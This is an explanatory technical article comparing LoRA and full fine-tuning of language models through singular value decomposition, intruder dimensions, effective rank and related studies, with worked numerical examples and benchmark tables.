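# Intruder dimensions and spectral differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning of language models

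## How LoRA and full fine-tuning change a weight matrix

Most large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge general corpus, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as worked maths problems or answers to users' questions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which takes far less memory.

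LoRA and full fine-tuning often reach about the same score on a task, but their weights can differ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weights directly and found that LoRA adds strong new directions unlike any of the dominant directions in the pretrained weights. They named these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them.

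### The weight matrix and the adapter

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that vector by several weight matrices to produce new vectors. In Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta used throughout this literature, many of the matrices have 4096 rows and 4096 columns. If $W_0$ is one such matrix after pretraining, fine-tuning turns it into $W_0 + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the update.

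Full fine-tuning leaves all 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries of the update free. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced it with a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has 4096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4096 columns. The rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in the update, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. At $r = 16$ each thin matrix has 65,536 entries, so the pair, known as an adapter, has 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix. Before training, $A$ holds random Gaussian numbers and $B$ is all zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained model. After training, one can add the update to $W_0$ and run the model at its original speed.

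Much of LoRA's memory saving comes from the optimizer, which keeps running statistics only for the weights it trains. Hu and colleagues cut training memory for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Using $r = 4$ on two types of attention matrix, they also cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

### Singular vectors, and three ways of measuring

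Whatever its size, a matrix acts on a vector in three moves: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds the axes. It splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a stretch factor. The directions are singular vectors and the factors are singular values. Take

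$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ 8 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends the vector (1, 0) to (6, 8), which has length 10, and (0, 1) to (−4, 3), which has length 5. The two outputs are perpendicular, because 6 × (−4) + 8 × 3 = 0. So the singular values are 10 and 5, the input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In most matrices the input directions are also tilted away from the coordinate axes, and finding them takes a computer, but the result has the same form. By convention, singular values are listed from largest to smallest, and the singular vectors with the largest values are called the leading ones.

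The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The LoRA update $BA$ maps its input to $r$ numbers before producing an output, so its rank cannot exceed $r$. At $r = 16$, the update is a sum of at most 16 rank-one matrices, no matter how long training runs.

Researchers compare singular vectors from before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only its absolute value matters here, because reversing both the input and output directions of a piece leaves it unchanged.

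The output singular vectors of a 4096 × 4096 matrix form a complete set of axes, but a vector can still be nearly orthogonal to all of them. In two dimensions, a vector halfway between the axes has cosine 0.71 with both. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out in an appendix that a vector in $n$ dimensions that leans equally towards every axis has cosine $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. For $n = 4096$, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. For a random direction, the largest of the 4096 cosines is typically around 0.06.

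Rank is a blunt measure, because a singular value of 0.001 counts for as much as one of 1000. Effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, corrects for this. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares $p_i$, then compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

For $M$, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89. If the second singular value were 0.1 instead of 5, the rank would still be 2, but the effective rank would drop to 1.06. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that the effective rank reaches its maximum, which is the ordinary rank, when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

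Perplexity measures the model's predictions rather than its weights. It is $e$ raised to the loss that training minimizes, which is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If perplexity on general text rises after fine-tuning, the model has forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining. The other common sign of forgetting is a lower score on benchmarks unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

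### The first training step

The two methods part company at the very first step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix, that is, a table showing how much the loss would rise if each entry rose slightly. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves against it, so full fine-tuning starts with

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G$$

LoRA can change only $A$ and $B$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r} G A^{\top}$ and the gradient for $A$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r} B^{\top} G$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the second of these vanishes and $A$ stays put for one step. $B$ moves from zero to $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r} G A_0^{\top}$, where $A_0$ is the random starting matrix. Putting this back into the formula for the update gives

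$$\Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\, A_0^{\top}A_0$$

Apart from a constant, the two updates differ only by the factor $A_0^{\top}A_0$. This factor acts approximately as a projection, keeping the part of the gradient that lies along the $r$ random rows of $A_0$ and discarding the rest. For example, suppose the gradient $G$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and $A_0$ is the single row (0.6, 0.8). With the constants set to 1, full fine-tuning lowers the top left entry of the weight matrix by 1. LoRA lowers that entry by 0.36 and also lowers the entry to its right by 0.48, even though the gradient there is zero.

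At realistic sizes the mismatch is much larger. Projecting a vector in a 4096-dimensional space onto a random 16-dimensional subspace keeps on average 16/4096, or 1/256, of its squared length. The cosine similarity between the first LoRA update and the first full fine-tuning update, each flattened into a vector, is therefore about 1/16. The two updates are nearly perpendicular, although either will lower the loss if it is small enough.

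This derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Practitioners mostly use Adam, which rescales the gradient entry by entry, so the exact formula no longer holds. But LoRA's first update still has rank at most $r$ and lies within the span of the random rows of $A_0$. LoRA does not stay in that span, because $A$ also begins to change once $B$ is no longer zero. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) treats LoRA as a lossy compression of the gradient, with quality that depends on whether $A_0^{\top}A_0$ preserves the directions that dominate the update, which is left to chance when $A_0$ is random.

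### Why researchers expected equivalence

Although LoRA and full fine-tuning take different first steps, some people expected them to reach the same solution because of earlier work on how few trainable parameters a task needs. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a test that trains only the $d$ coordinates of a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the model's parameter space, and raises $d$ until the result is good enough. The smallest such $d$ is the task's intrinsic dimension.

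*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the test to pretrained language models, defining "good enough" as 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large, a text-classifying model with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 coordinates to reach that threshold on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples. The number of coordinates needed fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower for larger models.

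Inspired by this, Hu and colleagues conjectured that the update to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". But training few coordinates does not imply a low-rank update. A random direction in parameter space changes every entry of a weight matrix, so training even one coordinate along it produces a full-rank update. The 90% threshold is also well short of matching full fine-tuning, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured dimension depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer.

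The conjecture still did well in practice. On GPT-3, LoRA scored 73.4% or 74.0%, depending on adapter size, at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored about 91.6% against 89.5%. When Hu and colleagues adapted two or more types of attention matrix, raising the rank from 1 to 64 barely changed the scores. They also found that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 shared only about the top direction, and suspected that the remaining directions were mostly noise. But every update they analyzed came from a LoRA run, which can show that a good low-rank solution exists but not that full fine-tuning finds one. They also did not expect a small $r$ to suffice for every task, and gave the example of fine-tuning a model in a language absent from its pretraining.

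### Why others doubted it

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) chose harder tasks, training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They used either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction tuning on questions and answers, and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. After continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning scored 0.263 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.224, roughly what full fine-tuning had reached with a fifth of the data. In instruction tuning on code, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497), but the more usual rank 16 scored only 0.358 after four epochs (passes through the data).

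LoRA also forgot less when trained on code. After the 20 billion tokens, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 0.617 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 for full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same. A model that learns less might also forget less, so these runs don't show whether LoRA forgets less at equal accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues later studied that question.

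Biderman and colleagues computed the SVD of the full fine-tuning updates $\Delta W$ in the code runs and counted how many singular directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and it grew with further training. In one attention matrix it was about 2000 of a possible 4096, though the singular values of the fine-tuned matrix had hardly changed from those of $W_0$.

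This is evidence against the conjecture as a description of what full fine-tuning does, but it is weaker than it first appears. Biderman and colleagues showed that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum, so a high rank need not mean that the model uses all those directions for the task. They also acknowledged that low-rank solutions might exist even if full fine-tuning does not typically find them. They analysed only continued pretraining, where the updates might well have higher rank than in ordinary instruction tuning.

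### Where the performance comparison stands

The dispute over task performance has since narrowed considerably. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning, step for step and in final loss, on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, provided two conditions were met. First, the adapters have to cover all the layers, especially the large feed-forward blocks that hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of parameters. Second, the adapter needs enough capacity for the data. Low-rank runs followed the same loss curve as the others at first and then fell behind, with higher ranks falling behind later.

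The capacity condition largely reconciles this result with that of Biderman and colleagues, whose largest gaps came from continued pretraining on billions of tokens. It also explains why even rank 1 was enough in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each attempt. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that each attempt supplies about one bit of information, so 320,000 attempts supply far less than the three million parameters of a rank-1 adapter on an eight-billion-parameter model can hold. LoRA also needs only slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per training pass, because it doesn't compute the full gradient $G$. In some settings, however, averaging each step over a large batch of examples hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and this happened at every rank.

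In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran 72 matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning across nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72, but LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model.

The learning rate probably explains much of the older disagreement. LoRA's best learning rate is about 10 times that of full fine-tuning according to Thinking Machines Lab, and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues, so a rate that suits one method will handicap the other. A poorly chosen rate also hurts LoRA more. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison on classifying unsafe prompts, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points at learning rates fixed in advance. Both rates turned out to be four times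 too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. Yet Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 earlier papers on LoRA and its variants in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate at all.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach similar accuracy with very different weight updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI and got 87.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 87.0% with LoRA at rank 8. The full fine-tuning updates had effective ranks above 400, while those of the LoRA updates could not exceed 8.

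## Comparing weights before and after: the original finding

Effective rank describes the update, not the weight matrix that results from adding it. The singular values of the fine-tuned matrix don't fully describe how it changed either. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code hardly changes them, but two matrices can have the same singular values and quite different singular vectors. For example, the matrix $M$ has singular values 10 and 5. Rotating all its outputs by 90 degrees leaves those values the same but moves the leading output direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6).

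Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore compared the singular vectors themselves. They released the first version of their study in October 2024, and NeurIPS accepted a revised version in 2025 that covers more models.

### The definition and the counting procedure

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix $W_0$, and let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be those of the fine-tuned matrix, listed from the largest singular value down. The vector $y_j$ is an intruder dimension if

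$$\max_i \left|\cos(y_j, x_i)\right| < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the similarity cutoff. The comparison has to be between vectors of the same kind, output directions with output directions or input directions with input directions. To count the intruders in a model:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $W_0$ and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the $k$ singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values.
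3. For each of them, compute the absolute cosine similarity with every singular vector of $W_0$ and keep the largest value, the vector's best match.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its best match is below $\varepsilon$.
5. Do the same for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

Without the absolute value in step 3, an unchanged vector could count as an intruder, because its sign is arbitrary and software may return it pointing the opposite way.

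Step 3 also searches all of $W_0$, including the directions with small singular values. If fine-tuning strengthens a weak pretrained direction until it ranks among the top ten, that direction isn't an intruder, because it was already in $W_0$.

For example, let $W_0$ be the 9 × 9 diagonal matrix with entries 1.0, 0.9, ..., 0.2. Its singular vectors are the nine coordinate axes. Adding 10/9 to every entry of $W_0$ is a rank-1 update whose only nonzero singular value is 10 and whose direction makes the same angle with all nine axes. The leading singular vector of the new matrix has a singular value of about 10.6 and coordinates between 0.32 and 0.35. Its best match is therefore 0.35, which is below a cutoff of 0.5, so it is an intruder. The other eight vectors have best matches between 0.67 and 0.90, so the count of intruders is 1.

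The count depends on the cutoff even here. It drops to 0 at a cutoff of 0.3. It rises to 3 at 0.7 because two of the old directions have mixed with their neighbours enough that their similarity falls just below the cutoff.

### What a cutoff of 0.5 means

In $n$ dimensions, the squares of a vector's cosines with a complete set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its best match is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best match equals this minimum when the vector is equally close to every axis. In four dimensions the minimum is 0.5, so an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5 requires at least five dimensions.

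A more useful baseline is the best match of a random direction, which is about 0.06 in 4096 dimensions. This figure comes from treating each of the 4096 cosines as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64. The median of the largest absolute value among 4096 draws is the value that a single draw exceeds in magnitude with probability $\ln 2/4096$, or about 0.00017. That value is 3.76 standard deviations, or 3.76/64 = 0.059. Most matrices in RoBERTa-base have a side of 768, for which the same calculation gives 0.12.

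A cutoff of 0.5 is far above both figures. In 4096 dimensions it is 32 standard deviations, and the chance that a random direction reaches it is less than one in $10^{250}$. The procedure will therefore practically never miss a direction unrelated to the pretrained ones.

The cutoff can also count directions as intruders when they are related to the pretrained singular vectors. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a vector counts as an intruder if no single pretrained singular vector accounts for as much as a quarter of its squared length. A vector with a best match of 0.45 qualifies, although that is more than seven times the chance level. An equal mixture of five pretrained singular vectors also qualifies, because its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, even though it is made up entirely of old directions. The first version of the study described intruders as approximately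 orthogonal to the pretrained singular vectors, which is a stronger property than the cutoff requires.

This mixing happens most easily where singular values are close together, because even a small update can then rotate their vectors among themselves. If two singular values are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their vectors are equally valid. The largest singular values tend to have wider gaps between them, which is a good reason to look only at the top ones. In PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library for training adapters, the function for reducing intruder dimensions defaults to $k = 10$ and a cutoff of 0.5. According to the documentation, raising either number can produce more false positives.

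These figures also assume that the singular vectors span the whole space, as they do for a square matrix. The feed-forward matrices in LLaMA2-7B measure 4,096 by 11,008, so at most 4,096 singular vectors in the 11,008-dimensional space can have nonzero singular values. A new direction in the remaining 6,912 dimensions could have a cosine of zero with all of those vectors.

### The models

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained only the smallest of the models themselves. This was RoBERTa-base, which they fine-tuned on six classification tasks:

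- SST-2, judging whether a film review is positive or negative
- MNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- QQP, spotting duplicate questions
- FEVER, checking claims against evidence
- SIQA, common-sense questions about social situations
- WinoGrande, working out what an ambiguous word refers to

They trained for at most five epochs, with adapters on all the linear layers except the embeddings, and set $\alpha = 2r$. The first version covered ranks from 1 to 768. At rank 768, an adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix can in principle express any update that full fine-tuning can, because the update's rank is no longer restricted.

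The comparison is meant to be between models that do equally well on the task. The table gives percent test accuracy from the revised version of the study.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 1 | LoRA, r = 8 | LoRA, r = 16 | LoRA, r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| QQP | 91.5 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| MNLI | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
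| FEVER | 68.9 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| WinoGrande | 65.8 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| SIQA | 65.0 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 |

On the first four tasks, LoRA stays within about a point of full fine-tuning at every rank shown. The gap is larger on the two common-sense tasks, where LoRA at rank 64 scores more than three points lower than full fine-tuning.

For the larger models, Shuttleworth and colleagues used checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that other people had trained. They downloaded four public checkpoints of LLaMA-7B, Meta's first seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, all fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. Two were fully fine-tuned, one was trained with LoRA at rank 16, and one was trained with QLoRA at rank 64. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a compressed copy of the pretrained weights.

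For LLaMA2-7B, the study used checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues, who had instruction-tuned the model on either 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers (Magicoder-Evol-Instruct) or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems (MetaMathQA). The revised version added their models trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Each of these four sets has one fully fine-tuned model and LoRA models at ranks 16, 64 and 256, again with $\alpha = 2r$ and adapters on all layers. Biderman's team also trained a model at rank 2048 for the comparison.

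### How many intruders there were

The main counts use $k = 10$. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with six large weight matrices each, so there are 720 vectors to check in every model. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with seven matrices each, so there are 2240 vectors to check.

In RoBERTa-base, LoRA produced intruders at every rank up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. In LLaMA2-7B, even the rank-256 models had intruders, though the rank-2048 model had none. LoRA also produced more intruders than full fine-tuning on Alpaca. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the top ten vectors in all these settings. The difference between the methods is less clear beyond the top ten, especially for models trained on code.

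The intruders can't be merely a sign of poor learning, even though low-rank LoRA falls behind on hard tasks. The RoBERTa results are evidence of this, at least on the four tasks with closely matched accuracy. The rank-256 models of Biderman and colleagues are a better test because the tasks are harder. On code, LoRA at that rank reached the same HumanEval score as full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, its best score after instruction tuning was 0.634, against 0.642 for full fine-tuning. LoRA still left intruders in the weights on both tasks.

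The same argument doesn't work for the models trained on raw text. There, LoRA at rank 256 peaked at 0.203 on GSM8K and full fine-tuning at 0.293, so a difference in the weights could reflect how much each model had learned.

LoRA disturbs the leading singular vectors more than full fine-tuning does, even though its update has a much lower effective rank, with only a handful of active directions rather than hundreds. This is possible because an update with many directions can be weak in each of them. Suppose two updates have the same total squared size, but one spreads it evenly over 400 directions and the other over 8. Each direction of the second update is then about seven times ($\sqrt{400/8}$) as strong as each direction of the first. Real updates aren't so even and needn't be equal in size, but the example shows why a high-rank update can leave the leading singular vectors almost unchanged.

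### The shifted diagonal

Besides reducing each matrix to a single count, Shuttleworth and colleagues plotted the whole comparison as a grid. The pretrained singular vectors run along one side and the fine-tuned ones along the other, both in order of singular value. Each cell holds the absolute cosine similarity of one pair. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the grid would have ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

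After full fine-tuning, the diagonal stays clear, so each leading vector is still roughly the one that held the same place before training. After LoRA at low rank, some fine-tuned vectors, called intruders, have no strong match anywhere in the grid. Most vectors below an intruder still match an old one, but each is one place lower than before, so the bright line continues one step off the diagonal. A second intruder shifts the line by another step.

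The same pattern appears at the top of the list in the 9 × 9 example. The new first vector has no close match, the new second vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the old first one, and the new third vector has a cosine of 0.80 with the old second one.

The shifted diagonal is evidence that LoRA mostly leaves the old leading directions recognizable and inserts new ones among them. The count of unmatched vectors can't show this on its own, because it would also be high if training had scrambled all the leading vectors together. The shift also shows why comparing vectors by position would be misleading. A single intruder in first place would push every later vector down one position, so each would look different from the original vector in the same position even though only the intruder is new.

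### How an intruder grows during training

LoRA training starts with the pretrained matrix unchanged, so there are no intruders at first. To see how they arise, Shuttleworth and colleagues tracked singular vectors through many intermediate steps of a LoRA run, recording each vector's singular value and its best match among the pretrained singular vectors.

They found that an intruder dimension changes gradually during training. Its singular value rises, which moves it up the list of singular vectors, while its direction keeps turning.

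Gradually strengthening the update in the 9 × 9 example imitates this. The largest singular value is initially 1.

| Strength of the update | Largest singular value | Best match of its vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.35 |

The leading vector crosses the cutoff of 0.5 when the update is about as strong as the largest singular value of the original matrix. The vector turns away from its old direction continuously, with no abrupt change at the cutoff, and is called an "intruder" once it is below 0.5. In this example the direction of the update is fixed and only its strength grows, but in a real run $A$ and $B$ both keep changing, so the update's direction can change too.

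The gradual growth suggests that intruders come from training and not from the random initial values of $A_0$. Shuttleworth and colleagues also repeated the MNLI fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base with five random seeds. The choice of seed made a negligible difference to the number of intruders, which also points to training as the source.

They also trained on portions of MNLI of different sizes. At rank 8, more data led to more intruder dimensions. At rank 1, the number stayed about the same, which they attributed to the adapter's limited capacity. This is plausible because a rank-1 adapter can add only one direction to each matrix and may use it up early. But with a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset also means more training steps, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

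### Limits of the design

The study uses three base models. RoBERTa-base is a small text classifier from 2019, and the other two are seven-billion-parameter models from successive generations of the LLaMA family, both released in 2023. Only twelve models were fully fine-tuned, six from RoBERTa-base (one for each task) and six from LLaMA. "Almost never" fairly describes those twelve, but they are weak evidence for a general claim about full fine-tuning.

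Using existing checkpoints saved a great deal of computing but gave up control over how the models were trained. This weakens the Alpaca comparison most, because its four models came from different sources and may differ in learning rate, training length or choice of layers as well as in method. With only one LoRA model and one QLoRA model, the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

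The checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues are much better matched, since one team trained them all on the same data. However, the team used the best learning rate for each method, which was about ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. This is the right choice for comparing scores, but in a comparison of weights, either the low-rank update or the higher learning rate could be responsible for the intruder dimensions.

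A similar problem affects the RoBERTa results by rank. In the recipe from the first version, Shuttleworth and colleagues set $\alpha = 2r$ and kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate fixed at 0.0024. The learning rate therefore fell as the rank rose, from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Intruders disappeared at rank 64, but either the higher rank or the 64-fold lower learning rate might be the cause. When they held $\alpha$ at 8 instead, intruders appeared at high ranks too, so rank alone doesn't determine whether intruders appear.

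The raw intruder counts for RoBERTa-base and LLaMA2-7B aren't on a common scale, because the effects of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on matrix size. Ten vectors are 1.3% of the total in a 768 × 768 matrix and 0.24% in a 4096 × 4096 one. The gap between the cutoff $\varepsilon$ and the chance level also differs, since a random direction scores 0.12 in the smaller matrix and 0.06 in the larger. Shuttleworth and colleagues varied both settings, one at a time. The contrast at the top of the list still holds, with intruders in low-rank LoRA and hardly any in full fine-tuning.

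## Other measures, and whether full fine-tuning is free of intruders

The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends more on how many singular vectors one counts than on the similarity cutoff. Shuttleworth and colleagues found almost no intruders among the top ten singular vectors of fully fine-tuned models, even at cutoffs close to 0.9, where a vector counts as an intruder unless it lies within about 26 degrees of a pretrained one. Among lower-ranked vectors, the difference between the methods shrinks and sometimes reverses.

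### Counting through the whole spectrum

Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the cutoff at 0.5 and raised $k$ until it covered every singular vector. LoRA generally had more intruders than full fine-tuning at every $k$. On some RoBERTa-base tasks, however, full fine-tuning had more than rank-1 LoRA once $k$ passed four-fifths of the vectors. They attributed this to the small capacity of a rank-1 update and suggested that full fine-tuning may change the weak directions more than rank-1 LoRA does.

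The larger exception is LLaMA2-7B trained on the Magicoder programming questions, where the two methods had very similar numbers of intruders throughout the spectrum. So full fine-tuning does produce intruders, though hardly ever among the leading vectors.

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the exception to the large shift from ordinary language to code, but the learning rate could also explain it. According to the names of the public checkpoints, the fully fine-tuned code model was trained with a learning rate of 0.00005 and the mathematics model with 0.00001. A rate five times as high probably moved the weights further, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the programming data or the higher learning rate produced the extra intruders.

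### Why the weaker vectors turn so easily

Deep in the spectrum, a low best match is weaker evidence of a new direction, because singular values there lie close together. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, derive how singular vectors respond to a small change in a matrix. Let $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the singular values, output vectors and input vectors of $W_0$, and let $M_{ij} = u_i^\top \Delta W v_j$ be the strength with which the update sends the old input direction $j$ to the old output direction $i$. For small changes, the input vectors $i$ and $j$ rotate into each other by an angle of about

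$$\theta_{ij} \approx \frac{|\sigma_i M_{ij} + \sigma_j M_{ji}|}{|\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2|}$$

The denominator is the gap between the squared singular values. Compare two matrices that receive the same tiny update, 0.01 in each off-diagonal entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular vectors turn by 0.1 degrees in the first matrix and by 32 degrees in the second, where their highest cosine similarity to an old vector falls to 0.85. At a cutoff of 0.9, both vectors in the second matrix would count as unmatched, even though they still lie in the plane of the old pair and add no new direction.

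A large matrix has thousands of singular values that lie close to their neighbours. Suppose 4096 singular values were spread evenly between 0 and 4, about 0.001 apart. If a random full-rank update has a largest singular value of 0.1, its entries are typically about 0.0008. That is close to the spacing, so neighbouring singular vectors mix heavily. A leading vector whose singular value is 0.1 above all the others turns by only about three degrees in total, and its best match stays above 0.99. Real singular values aren't evenly spaced, but the example reproduces the pattern after full fine-tuning, where the leading vectors barely change and the rest are reshuffled.

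The intruders that full fine-tuning leaves far down the list of singular vectors may therefore be recombinations of old directions. A new direction appears at the top of the list only if it exceeds a critical strength, and the many directions of a full fine-tuning update may each be too weak.

### Every direction, weighted by its singular value

Sawada and Goyal mainly propose a training penalty that makes adapters use more of their rank, but they also measured the whole spectrum at once. They fine-tuned Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics problems, Hausa instructions and Czech–English translation. They trained only the down-projection matrices, the last in each layer's feed-forward block, so their "dense" fine-tuning is full fine-tuning of those matrices, not of the whole model.

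Each down-projection matrix has 896 rows and 4864 columns. The main LoRA runs used rank 896, the maximum for a matrix of this size, so LoRA could express every update that dense fine-tuning could. At that rank, an adapter has about 5.2 million parameters, more than the 4.4 million in the matrix.

They compared all 4864 input directions before and after training in one early, one middle and one late layer. They called a direction unaligned if its best match was below 0.9, then counted the unaligned directions and computed their share of the total singular value.

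| Method | Unaligned directions (of 4864) | Share of total singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fine-tuning | 4696 | 94.0% |
| LoRA, rank 896 | 4726 | 96.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 4512 | 82.3% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 3703 | 48.4% |
| SVF | 3822 | 0.1% |

Dense fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA look almost the same here. This is compatible with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding of no intruders among the top ten singular vectors after full fine-tuning, because ten vectors account for little of the total. If all 896 nonzero singular values were equal, ten would make up 1.1% of the sum. If the top ten were five times the average, they would still make up less than 6%. Dense fine-tuning could therefore keep all ten aligned while 94% of the total is unaligned. This is an inference, because an average over the whole spectrum doesn't show which vectors stayed aligned.

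The stricter cutoff also counts old directions that have mixed with their neighbours. In the 9 × 9 example, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the count from one vector to eight, seven of which are mixed old directions. The eight vectors together carry 98.5% of the total singular value.

The last row of the table works as a control. SVF, short for singular value fine-tuning, rescales the existing singular values and leaves the singular vectors alone, so an ideal measure would find nothing unaligned. The weighted share is close to zero, but the count is 3822 because of the matrix's shape. Only 896 of the 4864 input directions can have a nonzero singular value. The other 3968 span the null space, the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero. Their singular values are all zero, so the choice of axes within that space is arbitrary, and the software may return different axes before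 and after training.

Sawada and Goyal caution that the weighted share also depends on this arbitrary choice, because a fine-tuned direction could match one of the old null-space axes by chance. The effect is probably small, since null-space vectors of the fine-tuned matrix have zero weight and a close match with one of 3968 randomly oriented axes is very unlikely.

They also measured how well the old and new directions match overall. This measure turns the table of squared cosines into a soft one-to-one assignment and computes how spread out that assignment is. A score of 1 means it doesn't favor any pairing. With their settings, even perfectly matched directions would score about 0.24. Dense fine-tuning scored 0.90 and rank-896 LoRA 0.91. But SVF scored 0.78 without moving any direction that matters, so the arbitrary null-space axes must account for much of the score.

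The weighted share is the most informative of these numbers. By this measure, LoRA at rank 4 or 64 disturbs the pretrained directions less than dense fine-tuning does, which reverses the original contrast. A few strong directions can enter the top of the spectrum and still leave much of the rest in place.

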